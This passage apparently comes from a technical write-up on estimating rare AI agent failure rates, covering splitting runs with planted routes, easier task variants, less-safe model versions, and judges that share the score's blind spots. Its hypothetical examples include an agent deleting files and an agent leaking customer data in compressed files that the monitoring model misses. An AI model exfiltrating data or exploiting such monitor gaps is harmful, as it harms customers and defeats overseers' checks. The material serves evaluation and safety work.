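The evaluator then does several splitting runs, each with 100 starting trajectories, and counts how many find a failure by the planted route. Plain sampling with 100 trajectories would miss it about 61% of the time. With a score that rises along the route, splitting should miss it much less often, although the miss rate can't fall below 0.6%, the chance that none of the 100 starting trajectories gets the changed name. A miss rate near 61% means that splitting with this score is no better than plain sampling at finding failures by this route.

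Trajectories have to enter the planted route fairly often in this test. If only one trajectory in 100,000 got the changed name, nearly every run would miss the route under any score, so the result couldn't be used to judge the score. The people who design the score shouldn't know about the planted routes, and the runs that estimate the real failure probability have to leave those routes out.

The test assumes that natural hidden routes resemble the planted ones. If a score helps find 18 of 20 different planted routes, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 68% to 99%, but that interval applies only to the kinds of routes people think of planting.

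### Easier versions of the task

If a failure is too rare for plain sampling, an evaluator can change the task so that the failure happens more often, then compare splitting with a reference estimate on the changed task. This assumes that the same routes to failure matter in both versions, which depends on how the evaluator changes the task.

If the evaluator in the constructed example removes the confirmation prompt, every deletion command takes effect. The visible route then has a probability of 0.0001 and the hidden route 0.001. In 10,000 plain runs, the evaluator would see about 11 failures, ten of them by the hidden route, and so would almost certainly discover that route.

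Now suppose the evaluator uses a less cautious agent, which takes each of the five steps on the visible route half the time. That route's probability rises to about 3.1%, while the hidden route's stays at 0.01%. Splitting and plain sampling would both give about 3.1%, and the hidden route would add too little to the total to notice.

Language model researchers often have a less safe version of a model to work with. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates such versions and uses them for importance sampling. This matches the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the less safe version has to produce the kinds of harmful answers that matter for the original.

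Another method blends the two models' predictions for each next token. It measures the failure rate for several blends in which failures are common, then extrapolates the trend to the original model. In an example from an online discussion of the method, the less safe model often calls the user a "numbskull" but almost never a "buffoon". The original model says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Blending in the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation gives a failure rate of about one in a million. The true combined rate of the two insults is 11 times higher.

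### When the score and the judge share an error

In the cases so far, the evaluator could recognise a failure once it happened. A different problem arises when the score tracks a stand-in for the failure and the final judge mistakes that stand-in for the failure itself.

Suppose the failure is sending customer data to an outsider, and the same model provides both the progress score and the final verdict. The model recognises the data in plain text but not in a compressed file. If the agent leaks plain text in one of 100,000 runs and compressed files in four, a splitting run that works perfectly will estimate the failure rate at one in 100,000, when the true rate is five in 100,000. Every diagnostic can look normal because the run correctly estimates how often the model reports a leak.

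A reference estimate from plain runs doesn't help detect a judge's errors if it uses the same judge. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the classifier that helps guide the search also decides which texts in the reference sample count as harmful. Comparing the search's estimate with the reference therefore doesn't test whether the classifier's labels match what people would call harmful.

People can check for false alarms by reading some of the flagged trajectories, preferably from different ancestors. Missed failures are much harder to find. If they make up four in 100,000 of the unflagged trajectories, someone would have to read about 75,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the judge on failures it found itself doesn't help, since it will recognise all of them.

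A measure with different weaknesses is better. For data leaks, this could be a network log of how much data left the system, or fake customer records that trigger an alert when someone opens them elsewhere. The evaluator can apply it to plain runs and dropped trajectories as well as those the judge flagged.

If the check reveals a new kind of failure, the evaluator may not need to start again. Liu and colleagues prove that the saved texts from a weighted ensemble run still give an unbiased estimate after the definition of failure changes. They tested this by lowering the classifier's threshold after the run, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Three hybrid scores gave estimates between 28.5 and 29.5 in 100,000. Two methods that sample from a distribution altered to target the original failure gave estimates of only 11.3 and 12.1.

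This was a favourable test because the new failures were milder versions of the old ones, so the original score still guided the search roughly toward them. For the compressed files, the reused estimate would also be right on average, but the old score would not have helped the search find them. To get a precise estimate, the evaluator would need new runs with a score that registers compressed files.
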